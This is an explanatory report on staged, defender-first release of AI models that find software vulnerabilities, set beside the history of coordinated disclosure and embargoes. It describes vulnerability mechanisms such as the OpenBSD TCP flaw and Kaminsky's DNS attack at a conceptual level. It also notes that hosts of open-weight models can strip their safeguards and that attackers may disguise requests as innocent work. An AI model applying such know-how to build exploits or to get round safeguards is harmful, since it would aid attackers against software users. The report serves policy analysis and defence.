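# Giving cyber defenders the strongest AI first: staged release of vulnerability-finding models

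## What defender-first release is

Defender-first release means giving chosen defenders access to an AI model's strongest cyber capabilities before wider groups can use them. The defenders are software vendors, maintainers of open-source code (software whose source anyone may read and reuse), operators of infrastructure such as power and water, and government agencies. The aim is to give them time to repair their software before attackers have comparable tools that lack effective controls. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted the practice in April 2026 with its Project Glasswing programme, and its competitor OpenAI runs a similar one, Daybreak.

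The repair of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its security and used for firewalls, is a simple example. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that researchers at Anthropic gave an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, the OpenBSD source code in a sealed-off environment and essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test suspected weaknesses and wrote up the results. A thousand such runs cost under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, though nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

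The flaw was in OpenBSD's code for TCP, the protocol computers use to confirm to each other what data has arrived. A receiving machine may confirm separate ranges of bytes, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps between them. The code checked that the end of each confirmed range was plausible but never checked the start, so an attacker could send a range starting about 2^31 bytes away from the real position. At that distance a comparison of 32-bit numbers overflows, and the code treats the start as both below the gap and above the highest byte confirmed so far, which should be impossible. The system then deletes the only gap on its list, tries to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashes. An attacker could remotely crash any OpenBSD machine that answered TCP connections.

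Anthropic reported the flaw privately, and OpenBSD edited the source on 19 March. The patch from OpenBSD (2026) adds the missing check on the start of the range and a second check for an empty list. A developer who signs as bluhm (2026) announced the fix in *OpenBSD Errata* on 20 March, although the patch file is dated 25 March. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April in its launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), and wrote that it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the public first got an Anthropic model of that strength on 9 June, with restrictions on cyber work. OpenBSD's users thus had about eleven weeks to install the fix before that release.

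The OpenBSD case was favourable and fairly mild. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine, but there was no sign that it let them take control of one. Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, notes that OpenBSD labelled the patch a "reliability fix", and thinks that probably nobody ever carried out the attack. OpenBSD also patched the flaw quickly, but when Anthropic published its account in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of all the potential vulnerabilities the model had found.

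### Flaws, exploits and fixes

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the system should prevent. Many bugs never become vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview traced a vulnerability in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library, to a programming error from 2003 that became dangerous only in 2010, when developers reorganised the code around it.

An exploit is working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to produce an effect. For the OpenBSD flaw, the exploit is little more than a malformed confirmation message. Taking control of a machine usually requires a more complex exploit. In FreeBSD, a related operating system, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that splits its instructions across six network requests and gives a stranger on the internet full control of the server. In the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers,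 it found many flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not exploit any of them remotely because the kernel has several layers of defence. It did build Linux kernel exploits that work for an attacker who already has an ordinary user account.

The research organisation Epoch AI points out that an attacker needs both a weakness and an exploit for it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names exploit development as one of the primary motivations for Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

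A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, so no fix exists. The OpenBSD flaw was a zero-day until Anthropic reported it. A fix, or patch, protects users only once they install it. People who ran OpenBSD's automatic patching tool were safe by 25 March, but machines that nobody updated were arguably more exposed than before, because a published patch shows attackers where to look. Carlini and colleagues consider flaws that are publicly known and patched by the maker, but still present on many machines, to be in some ways more dangerous than zero-days.

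A flaw reported by a model is called a finding until a reviewer reproduces it, when it becomes a verified vulnerability. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 findings as of 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. That share includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers may not think worth fixing, so it is a better measure of whether the model finds real flaws than of how many of them matter.

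Safeguards block or detect harmful use of a model: training it to refuse, screening requests and answers with classifiers, and monitoring accounts. They work as long as the developer runs the model on its own servers. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download, run and modify, and its developer cannot take it back. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It noted that whoever hosts such a model can circumvent its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist clever prompts.

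### The 90-day convention

Anthropic's private report to OpenBSD followed coordinated disclosure, a custom much older than these models. The finder of a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details after a fix or a deadline, usually 90 days from discovery. If a patch comes sooner, the finder by convention publishes about 45 days after it, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The wait gives users time to update, while slow vendors have a reason to hurry because the details will be published at the deadline.

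Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) turns the custom into rules for the company's own findings. A maintainer who is making progress as the 90 days run out can ask for 14 more. If attackers are already using a critical flaw, the target for a patch or stopgap is seven days, which may be extended by seven more. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 30 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator and publishes at the deadline. After a patch, it generally waits 45 days before giving full technical details, so they ordinarily come out at most 135 days after the report.

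In the meantime, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash of each report, a short string computed from the text. Readers can't learn about the flaw from the hash, but once the report is public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had the finding when it claimed to.

In practice, publication can come earlier or later than the standard 45 and 90 days. Anthropic published its step-by-step explanation of the OpenBSD flaw on 7 April, though 45 days from OpenBSD's announcement would have been 4 May. Its policy allows a shorter wait where the details are already public, and anyone could read OpenBSD's patch. In June, the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day deadline without publication, and 168 more that were due to reach it in the next 30 days.

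Not everyone accepts a fixed deadline for publishing vulnerabilities. According to Tech Brew, Google and Microsoft clashed in 2015 when Google kept to its 90-day deadline and published a vulnerability. When OpenAI finds flaws in other people's software, its policy is usually to publish only once the vendor or maintainer has agreed. This is easier on overworked maintainers, but it leaves users of neglected software unaware of flaws for longer.

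### From the laboratory to everyone

Access to a model of this kind tends to widen in stages. During internal testing, only the developer's staff can use it. They learn what it can do, and outside the company, only the projects they choose to examine benefit. OpenBSD benefited at this stage from a report by people running the model. The risk is limited because few people have access, but they do not need to be experts to produce an exploit. Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview for one in the evening and had a working exploit by morning.

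A few named partners get access next. Project Glasswing started with eleven, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. A vendor with access can search source code that outsiders never see and fix flaws without waiting for someone to report them. Anthropic wrote that its partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity by 22 May. Outsiders can check little of that figure, since the details stay private until fixes are in place. The partners benefit first, followed by the customers who install their updates. An operating system or browser may have billions of such customers.

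The next stage extends access to a larger vetted group. Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), including operators of power, water and healthcare systems, few of which were in the first round. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. At this stage, organisations that run other people's software start to benefit, as well as those that write it. The group is still tiny compared with the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic thinks will probably need the most advanced tools.

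A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with cyber safeguards that pass certain cyber requests to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Ordinary users gain a better model for everything else. Defenders outside the vetted group gain less, because the filter also catches some of their legitimate work. An Anthropic product manager told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). Attackers gain a system they can probe for weaknesses. On 2 June Anthropic had written that it did not yet have safeguards both strong and precise enough for such a release, and that it knew of no other developer that did, so the broad rerouting looks like a decision to give up precision for now.

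The last stage begins when comparable models exist that nobody controls. In June, Anthropic expected that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. In August, Z.ai presented GLM-5.3. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that, by the company's own figures, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. It was well behind on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, with 54.4% against 78.0%. Z.ai also gave its model to selected security partners first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Once such a model's parameters are public, attackers can use it freely, and so can defenders who were not selected for early access.

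These stages overlap, and they begin again with each stronger model. On 5 November OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers in Daybreak Red, its tier for advanced security work, and promised that all approved customers in the tier would get it over the following weeks. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the whole tier received the previous model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, on the same day.

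### Who gets the model, and what it will do for them

A developer can stage a release by limiting who gets the model or by limiting which requests it answers for different users. Anthropic took the first approach with Mythos Preview, which only about 50 organisations received. Two months later it took the second, launching the same underlying model as Fable 5 for the public and as Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. A bank's security team with Mythos 5 can therefore get answers to some requests that the model won't answer for the public.

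Choosing who can use a model fails if an outsider gets hold of a login, or if the developer leaves out someone whose software matters. Limiting what the model will do fails if an attacker can disguise a request as innocent work, or if the filter stops a maintainer from testing her own code. Developers now combine the two methods. Since 6 October, Anthropic has offered security professionals three tiers of access, all of which include Anthropic's strongest models, and teams apply for the tier that suits their work.

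Staged release is older than defender-first release. In 2019, OpenAI published its text generator GPT-2 in steps, from the smallest version to the largest, citing the danger of misuse.

The case for staging the release of cyber capabilities depends on three questions. The first is whether giving defenders access first helps. It helps only to the extent that people fix flaws during the head start, and by 2 November Anthropic knew of fixes for 629 of the 5,087 findings it had reported. The second is how long the advantage lasts. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability, which is a short time to update the world's software. The third is who chooses the recipients. So far developers have mostly chosen them, and organisations spent the two months after Mythos Preview's announcement lobbying Anthropic for access.

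## The argument for strengthening defence before offence

The case for giving defenders early access to a powerful model rests on an older idea that the order in which technologies arrive affects how much harm they do. Philosophers and policy researchers developed this idea in work on nanotechnology and engineered diseases, well before AI models could find serious software flaws.

### From differential development to defensive acceleration

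The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). Michael Nielsen (2024) traces the term to that paper but notes that the concept is older. Bostrom thought governments probably couldn't stop everyone from developing a technology with large commercial potential, and with something like a self-replicating nanobot, a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can still influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He therefore wanted to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. For nanotechnology, that meant deploying defences before many independent powers had offensive capabilities, because a technology that many share is extremely hard to contain.

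A model that finds vulnerabilities doesn't fit neatly into Bostrom's division between offensive and defensive developments. He considered a development neutral for security if it advances offence and defence equally, unless responsible countries make it and thereby increase their lead over potential enemies. Defender-first release depends on a similar exception, with chosen companies and agencies in place of responsible countries.

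Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for governments, research funders and companies. They define the approach as influencing the relative timing of innovations to reduce a specific risk across a portfolio of technologies. They base it on climate policy, where advancing low-emission technologies early reduces the harm from older ones. They name defensive, safety and substitute technologies as worth advancing. For vulnerability-finding models, faster patching tools would be defensive technologies, classifiers that block misuse would be safety technologies, and a model that could repair code but not attack it, if anyone could build one, would be a substitute.

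Sandbrink and colleagues also say the approach requires somebody who can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and they find that both are sometimes possible. Anthropic met both requirements unusually well in April 2026, since it had tested what Mythos Preview could do and could decide who used the model. An earlier version of *Differential technology development* called the approach a principle of responsible innovation, while the revised version presents it more modestly, as one lens for generating options.

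Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, added a political argument for strengthening defence first. In late 2023 he published a long essay in response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, as Fortune (2023) reported. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, calls his position "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants to speed up technology overall, favouring whatever makes defence easier, but he objects to defences that give a central authority more power. He argues that where attack is easy, somebody can pose as the protector and stay in charge permanently. A central authority can also be wrong, and he cites the World Health Organization, which for years did not acknowledge that Covid is airborne. Releasing models to defenders first meets only part of his standard, because it strengthens defence but lets a company decide which defenders to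 strengthen.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who expect very powerful AI within a few years. They argued that there is no time to build all the good defences, so somebody must also slow the dangerous technology down. Buterin's preferred answer is legal liability. One version would make the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks into it while causing a catastrophe, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. If liability proved too weak, he would support having the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Restricting one model's cyber skills for a few months is a much smaller intervention, and it works only until someone else releases a similar model.

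### Differential access

Bostrom, Sandbrink and Buterin mostly discuss which technologies to advance. Attackers and defenders both want the same vulnerability-finding model, so its developer has to choose among users rather than technologies. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, called this choice "differential access" in 2025. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* defines it as a strategy of shaping access to advanced AI cyber capabilities to give defenders an advantage over attackers. It describes three approaches, with stricter ones for more dangerous capabilities.

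Promote Access suits lower-risk capabilities. The developer opens the model to everyone, possibly by publishing its parameters, and may subsidise defenders who would otherwise be slow to adopt it. This encourages experiments, but nobody oversees them closely.

Manage Access, meant for medium risks, sets what users can do according to who they are. A major operating-system maker might get the full model with minimal safeguards, a vetted independent researcher might get help with a demonstration exploit but not with a whole attack campaign, and the public would get a version with the usual blocks. This scheme is costly to administer and may favour organisations that already have good security teams.

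Deny by Default keeps the capability from everyone except a few selected defenders. IAPS reserves this approach for extreme cases, such as a system that gives poorly funded hackers the abilities of a state, or one that finds and exploits flaws so quickly that private reporting to vendors no longer works.

To choose among them, a developer first tests the model. IAPS suggests rating its skill from 0 (none) to 6 (equal to that of a well-resourced state). A model's overall score is its highest in any area. The developer then sets a goal, such as fewer vulnerabilities in widely used open-source libraries, and looks for defenders who can help achieve it. It judges them by how securely they can use the model and how much other people depend on them. More capable models generally require more mature defenders, though monitoring and technical controls can allow a wider group to have access.

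Defenders keep their priority even under Deny by Default because withholding a model from them doesn't stop attackers from getting similar capabilities. Attackers may steal the model, use an open-weight model that is slightly behind, or, if they work for a state, build their own. Defenders who had never used the capability would then be unprepared for attacks that rely on it, a danger that IAPS calls an "offensive overhang". A developer that considers the model too dangerous to share could still help defenders, for example by running the model itself to test the networks of hospitals or water companies as a service.

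IAPS also proposed a small coalition of AI developers and organisations central to the software supply chain. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) point out in *Beyond Glasswing* that their 2025 report gave Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as examples. All three became partners in Project Glasswing eleven months later.

### Testing the premises

The argument for defender-first release has four premises. The ability to find flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Defenders who get this ability first can use it before attackers catch up. Serious flaws are few enough that fixing them matters. Defenders will find the flaws that attackers would have found.

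Attackers and defenders do largely rely on the same skills. A program that breaks into a company's network as a test shows the company what to repair, and would show an intruder where to enter. But attackers might gain more from the same improvement in skill. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives several reasons. Defenders have to protect everything they run, while an attacker can use an expensive model on one promising target. Attackers who don't mind collateral damage can also tolerate an unreliable model better than a hospital can.

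Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for an attacker's advantage in cyber conflict and nine for a defender's. For example, attackers choose the time and the target, while defenders design the network and can watch what happens on it. He concluded that no single answer covers the whole field. The case for restricting AI to defenders for a period doesn't depend on such an answer, but it is stronger if AI would favour attackers once everyone has it.

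The value of a head start depends on what defenders do with the time. They have advantages, since a vendor can read its own source code and a fix can remove a flaw for good. But Ee and Kraprayoon observe that current models seem much better at speeding up discovery than patch development. Developers must test each change because a bad one can break working systems, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did at airports in 2024. In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, the Washington think tank CSIS likewise links the benefit of these models to rapid prioritisation and effective repair. By November Anthropic knew of fixes for only about an eighth of the findings it had reported, so discovery has far outpaced repair. Many organisations are also slow to install the fixes that do exist.

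The OpenBSD search cost just under $20,000. At that price, searching ten thousand projects once would cost nearly $200 million. Large companies could afford that together, but a volunteer maintainer couldn't pay for a new search every time the code changed.

### Sparse or dense

People have long disputed whether fixing flaws makes software much safer. In 2014 the security writer Bruce Schneier asked in *The Atlantic* whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, each fix removes a significant share of what attackers could use. If they are dense, attackers and defenders searching the same program will mostly find different flaws, so fixing the ones defenders find does little to stop attackers. Schneier thought they were dense.

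Dan Geer, then security chief at In-Q-Tel, an investment fund with ties to the CIA, addressed the question at the Black Hat security conference that summer. He said that removing one flaw clearly helps if there are only six, but makes no detectable difference if there are six thousand. He believed flaws were scarce enough that the US government could buy every one on the market, at ten times any rival bid, and make them all public.

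Most bugs are of little use to an attacker. None of the Linux kernel flaws that Mythos Preview found, for instance, led to a remote exploit. A program may therefore have many bugs but few ways for an attacker to take control of it, and the latter matter more. Both also vary from one program to another. So the almost 38,000 findings that Anthropic's dashboard listed in 2026 support Schneier less than they first seem to.

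In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe considered what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They argued that in some contests, including the search for software flaws, this helps attackers at first and defenders later, once defenders have covered nearly all the weak points.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a program has 100 serious flaws, that attackers and defenders each find the same share *p* of them, and that their searches are independent. If defenders fix everything they find in time, attackers can use only the flaws that they found and defenders missed, which is 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) on average. That leaves attackers with 9 usable flaws when both sides find 10%, 25 when both find 50%, and 9 when both find 90%. In this model, better tools for both sides hurt defenders until each side finds half the flaws, and help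 them after that.

The calculation also shows how much defenders gain by going first. Both sides would find the same 100 × *p* × *p* flaws. If they start on the same day, attackers can use these shared flaws until users install the fixes, but a sufficient head start removes them before attackers can use them. At 50%, attackers would find 50 flaws, and the head start removes 25 of them. At 1%, they would find one, which defenders would almost certainly have missed. Whatever fraction of all flaws defenders find, the head start removes that same fraction of the flaws attackers would find. Even dense flaws are manageable if defenders search thoroughly enough, but a superficial search achieves very little.

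Real searches aren't independent, because two people who run similar models on the same code will probably find many of the same vulnerabilities. This overlap makes a head start more valuable. Chance still affects what each search finds, as it did in the thousand runs on OpenBSD. Studies of human researchers give different estimates of how often two parties discover the same vulnerability, and they may be a poor guide to models. Developers also keep introducing new flaws, so defenders have to repeat the search.

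Probably nobody ever used the OpenBSD flaw, and if no comparable model had been on the way, fixing it might have prevented no attacks. Early repair helps mainly with flaws that were safe because they were obscure and that the next generation of tools would expose.

### When restriction does more good than harm

Restriction helps when

harm avoided by early fixes > harm from leaks + harm to excluded defenders.

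The alternative to staged release here is giving everyone the same model on the same day. A developer that was instead considering keeping the model entirely to itself would have to account for the risk of theft that even a careful release to partners adds.

Early fixes prevent some attacks that would have happened under a general release, because users install the fix before attackers can use the flaw. The harm avoided depends on how many serious flaws defenders find, how many users install the fixes in time, how likely attackers were to find and use the same flaws, and how much damage each attack would have done. These factors multiply, so a low value for any one makes the benefit small. Fixes also don't stop criminals who get in with a stolen password.

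Harm from leaks is the damage that follows when restricted access fails. Someone may steal a partner's login, copy the model or obtain a list of unfixed flaws. The first quantity assumes perfect secrecy, so this one subtracts what attackers gain from leaks. It grows with how many people have access and how long flaws remain open. A leaked list can be worse than a general release of the model, because attackers would already know the flaws while most defenders still lacked the tool to find them.

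Staged release harms excluded defenders when they suffer attacks that they could have prevented with the model. This harm is low while attackers have no similar model and rises as other models catch up. Ee and Kraprayoon add drawbacks that affect everyone: useful products arrive later, people are divided into those with access and those without, and outsiders struggle to check whether the model is as good as its developer claims.

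Suppose, for illustration, that early fixes would prevent 100 serious break-ins, leaks would cause 20, and excluded organisations would suffer 30 that the model could have helped them prevent. Restricting access would then prevent a net 50 break-ins. But if attackers already have a model almost as good, they will use many of the flaws before the fixes arrive. Early fixes might then prevent only 30 break-ins, and restriction would do more harm than good. Whether restriction helps can therefore change within months, even if the programme stays the same.

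### The case for broad early access

OpenAI thinks a very small group of partners is the wrong choice. Its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in the same month as Project Glasswing, argues that attackers will not wait and that existing models, even mid-tier ones, already give them useful help. Defence depends on a wide range of organisations, from cloud companies to local governments. OpenAI therefore proposes "controlled acceleration", which means quickly giving advanced capabilities to trusted defenders throughout that range, with stronger vetting and monitoring for more powerful or permissive models. Small hospitals, school districts and water utilities that can't run such a model themselves would benefit through security companies and other intermediaries. OpenAI has also argued that it learns most by releasing systems carefully and improving them over time.

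OpenAI considers the harm to excluded defenders large and believes that vetting can keep misuse low. IAPS shares part of the concern. Its *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* notes that federal agencies and infrastructure operators appear less involved in the developers' programmes than big technology firms, and that developers can't see the whole threat when they design the programmes.

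The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, goes further and opposes tiered access. It argues that if a bank and an attacker had the same model, the bank would have the advantage, because it can continuously scan its own source code and fix the flaws it finds. R Street also takes the traditional argument for open-source software, that code is safer when many people can inspect it, and applies it to the models that now read the code. It doubts that restriction keeps much from attackers, citing tests by Aisle, a company that sells vulnerability repair. In those tests, all eight openly available models detected the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had made famous, and one small open model also recovered the core of the OpenBSD flaw.

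The tests support a weaker conclusion than the one R Street draws. Aisle gave its models the relevant code, so they didn't have to find it in an entire operating system, which is much harder. Anthropic also restricted Mythos Preview largely because it could exploit flaws, which is a different task from detecting them. R Street also notes that Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, scored 66.6% on the CyberGym test, against 83.1% for Mythos Preview. But if that gap is small enough for attackers to manage without the restricted model, excluded defenders could manage without it too.

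The bank example leaves out the time that patching takes. A bank runs a great deal of software that it didn't write, so it must wait for the vendor's fix, then test and install it. An attacker who gets the model on the same day as the bank needs only one working exploit before the bank finishes patching. Giving vendors the model first shortens that exposure for every bank, including those that never use the model. OpenAI accepts some of this reasoning, since its plan rejects unrestricted release, but the plan also rejects limiting access to a small closed group. Its dispute with Anthropic is therefore mainly over how many defenders to admit and how quickly, and each one admitted is another possible source of a leak.

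In a different reply that applies to both companies, Ee and Kraprayoon argue that access alone would do little for the many hospitals, utilities and ports that lack the staff to use a powerful model safely. These organisations need both tools that fit their systems and engineers to install them, and Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to help pay for these during the head start. They warn that restricting access without this support only postpones the danger, especially as open-weight models have tended to trail the best closed ones by about eight months.

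That reply is weakest for skilled people outside the chosen group. An independent researcher or the maintainer of a small but widely used library might have started fixing flaws on the first day, so the delay is a real loss for them.

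## Earlier practice: telling selected vendors before the public

Long before the staged release of AI models, people who found flaws in shared code had to decide which companies to tell first. The custom of a private report and a 90-day deadline suits cases with one finder and one vendor. When several vendors ship the same flawed code, the first to publish a fix reveals the flaw in the others' products to attackers. The vendors therefore agree on an embargo, keeping the flaw secret until a set date and then releasing their fixes together.

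### How an embargo runs

An embargo starts when the finder of a flaw writes to the vendor's security address and explains how to reproduce it. The two then agree on a timetable. If the vendor doesn't answer, or there are too many vendors for one person to handle, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, one of the oldest. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the work as gathering information from finders and coordinating how the parties share it.

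The next step is deciding whom to tell. *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), from FIRST, an international forum of security response teams, distinguishes the upstream vendor, which makes a component, from the downstream vendors that build it into their own products. Peer vendors, such as OpenSSL and GnuTLS, wrote separate code for the same job and may have made the same mistake. This step often goes wrong because the finder of a flaw in an open-source library can't know everyone who uses it, and the library's maintainers may not know either. FIRST adds that a vendor may deliberately not tell its peers, to gain a competitive advantage.

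Each vendor then prepares and tests its own fix, and this is when secrecy is hardest to keep. jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026) estimates that a couple of dozen people at a single company may see one report, including managers, lawyers and executives. An embargo between two vendors is therefore much more likely to hold than one among twenty.

On the agreed date, all the vendors publish their fixes and advisories. Some warn their users beforehand that fixes are coming, without describing the flaws. The OpenSSL project, whose library encrypts much of the web's traffic, announced on 28 April 2016 that it would fix several serious flaws on 3 May. The notice gave administrators five days to prepare while revealing almost nothing to attackers.

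If details of a flaw get out early, vendors hurry to finish their fixes and meanwhile tell users how to protect themselves, for example by switching off the affected feature. In 2023 Phoenix Technologies by mistake published its advisory on LogoFAIL, a set of flaws in the software that starts a computer, eight days too soon. FIRST suggests that groups sharing such information could expel a member who leaks it. An embargo can also fail without a leak, if someone else finds the flaw independently. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists a second report of an embargoed flaw among the problems coordinators should expect. When one arrives, an attacker may have found the flaw too.

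### DNS, Heartbleed, Meltdown and Spectre

In early 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to redirect internet traffic by attacking DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. A DNS server that looks up a name attaches a 16-bit number to its query and accepts the first reply with the same number. An attacker could send forged replies and try to guess the number, but after a failed attempt the attacker normally had to wait a long time for the server to send another query. Kaminsky's attack avoided the wait by making the server look up one nonexistent name after another under the same domain. Each lookup gave the attacker a new chance, and a single successful forgery could let the attacker take over the whole domain.

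Sixteen experts met at Microsoft's headquarters on 31 March to plan a response, and on 8 July the major vendors released patches together. The patched servers sent each question from a randomly chosen port, so an attacker had to guess the port as well as the number. FIRST notes that one DNS program, djbdns, had done this since 1999, but many others did so only after someone demonstrated a practical attack. The fix also helped to keep Kaminsky's method secret, because random ports make many kinds of forgery harder and so didn't show which one he had found.

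Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate until he gave a talk on 6 August. On 21 July Thomas Dullien, who publishes as Halvar Flake, posted a guess that was essentially right. The security firm Matasano, which already knew the details, then briefly published a full explanation, and working exploits followed within days. The details had stayed secret for the 14 weeks vendors needed to write the patches, but administrators had 13 days to install them before the details came out, instead of the 29 Kaminsky had wanted.

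Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, became public on 7 April 2014. An attacker could send a server a short message and ask for it back, while giving its length as up to 64 kilobytes. OpenSSL didn't check the length, so the server returned the message along with whatever was next to it in memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. Neel Mehta of Google reported the flaw to OpenSSL on 1 April. By then Google had patched its own servers, and so had the network company CloudFlare, after receiving a warning. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, learned of the flaw on 6 April. Amazon's cloud business and Yahoo learned of it only when it became public.

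OpenSSL had planned to publish on 9 April, but engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found the same flaw independently within days of Google's report. OpenSSL's developers decided that two discoveries so close together made waiting too risky. Attackers soon used the flaw to steal about 900 taxpayers' social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency. OpenSSL could hardly have told every website operator in advance without telling attackers as well. The way early notice spread is harder to justify, because it depended largely on whom the finders and a few vendors happened to contact.

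The embargo on Meltdown and Spectre lasted much longer. Modern processors save time by running instructions before checking whether the program may run them. They discard the result if the check fails, but the work still leaves traces in the processor's fast memory that a malicious program can use to read other programs' secrets. Google researchers told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and ARM about Spectre on 1 June 2017 and reported Meltdown soon afterwards. The companies eventually agreed to publish on 9 January 2018, more than seven months after the first report.

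The companies published six days earlier than planned. Linux developers work in public, and outsiders noticed them rushing through an unusually large change to how the kernel handles memory. In late December an AMD engineer explained on a public mailing list why his company's chips didn't need the change, which pointed to the cause. The Register, a technology news site, reported a serious processor flaw on 2 January, and the companies published the next day. jericho.blog blames a vendor that quietly put fixes in a public repository and assumed nobody would recognise them.

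Many of those left out were angry. Smaller cloud companies had to protect their customers without the months of preparation that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, complained that Intel had kept the Linux distributors from talking to one another, so each worked on its own fix. US-CERT, the American government's cyber emergency team, learned of the flaws from public reports. In January 2018, The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had given early notice to some customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. Critics worried that the Chinese government could have learned of the flaws before the American one, although no evidence emerged that it had. Intel told Congress in February that it had seen no sign of attackers using the flaws.

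Intel had commercial reasons to tell large customers, who needed to test the fixes, but no comparable reason to tell a government agency. When vendors alone decide who is told during an embargo, they will tend to include their business partners.

### A two-week limit

Makers of Linux distributions, the complete operating systems built around the Linux kernel, use a standing mailing list called linux-distros for flaws that affect several of them. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* limits the embargo on publishing a flaw to 14 days and recommends fewer than seven. The finder should normally contact the software's own developers first, and must do so for kernel flaws, so that a fix is ready when the distributors hear of the flaw. The distributors then only need to adapt and test the fix and prepare their updates. When the embargo ends, the finder must post enough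 detail on a public list for everyone else to fix their systems.

A distribution can join only if people outside its organisation use it and it has, for at least a year, released fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public. Openwall set the second condition because early notice does little for users whose distributor is slow to fix flaws. An existing member or another known participant must vouch for the applicant, and the discussion of each application is public. Members may use what they learn only to fix the flaw for their users or, in rare cases, to protect their own essential infrastructure. They may not tell their customers, or colleagues who don't need to know. A member who leaks information must report the leak at once and investigate it.

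Such a short embargo suits flaws in a single body of code better than flaws in hardware. In *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, the list's administrator, Solar Designer (2023), accepted that 14 days might be too few for many of the processor flaws reported since mid-2017, and was glad that almost none of them had come to the list.

Most embargoes on the list are brief. Openwall (2026) counted 139 reports from January to October 2026, with a median of 6.73 days between the private and public reports. A few embargoes lasted far longer than the rules allow. The longest lasted almost 58 days and covered a supposed chain of flaws in software that starts Linux machines, which the public post described as "AI slop".

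The workload has grown much more than embargo lengths have changed. From January to July 2026 the list received 91 reports, up from 44 in the same months of 2025, when the median embargo was 7.01 days (Openwall, 2025). A single report can also cover many flaws. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, gave the list advance notice of four flaws in March and 24 in October.

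### Microsoft's standing programme

Microsoft has given security companies early details of flaws in its software since 2008 through the Microsoft Active Protections Program, or MAPP. Members make products such as antivirus software and intrusion detectors, which they can update to recognise attacks that use the flaws. This protects customers who haven't yet installed Microsoft's patch, though members can't repair Windows itself. Members receive technical descriptions of the flaws under a confidentiality agreement and, in some cases, code that demonstrates them. Newer members have typically received this material a day before Microsoft's monthly security release, and more trusted ones up to five days before.

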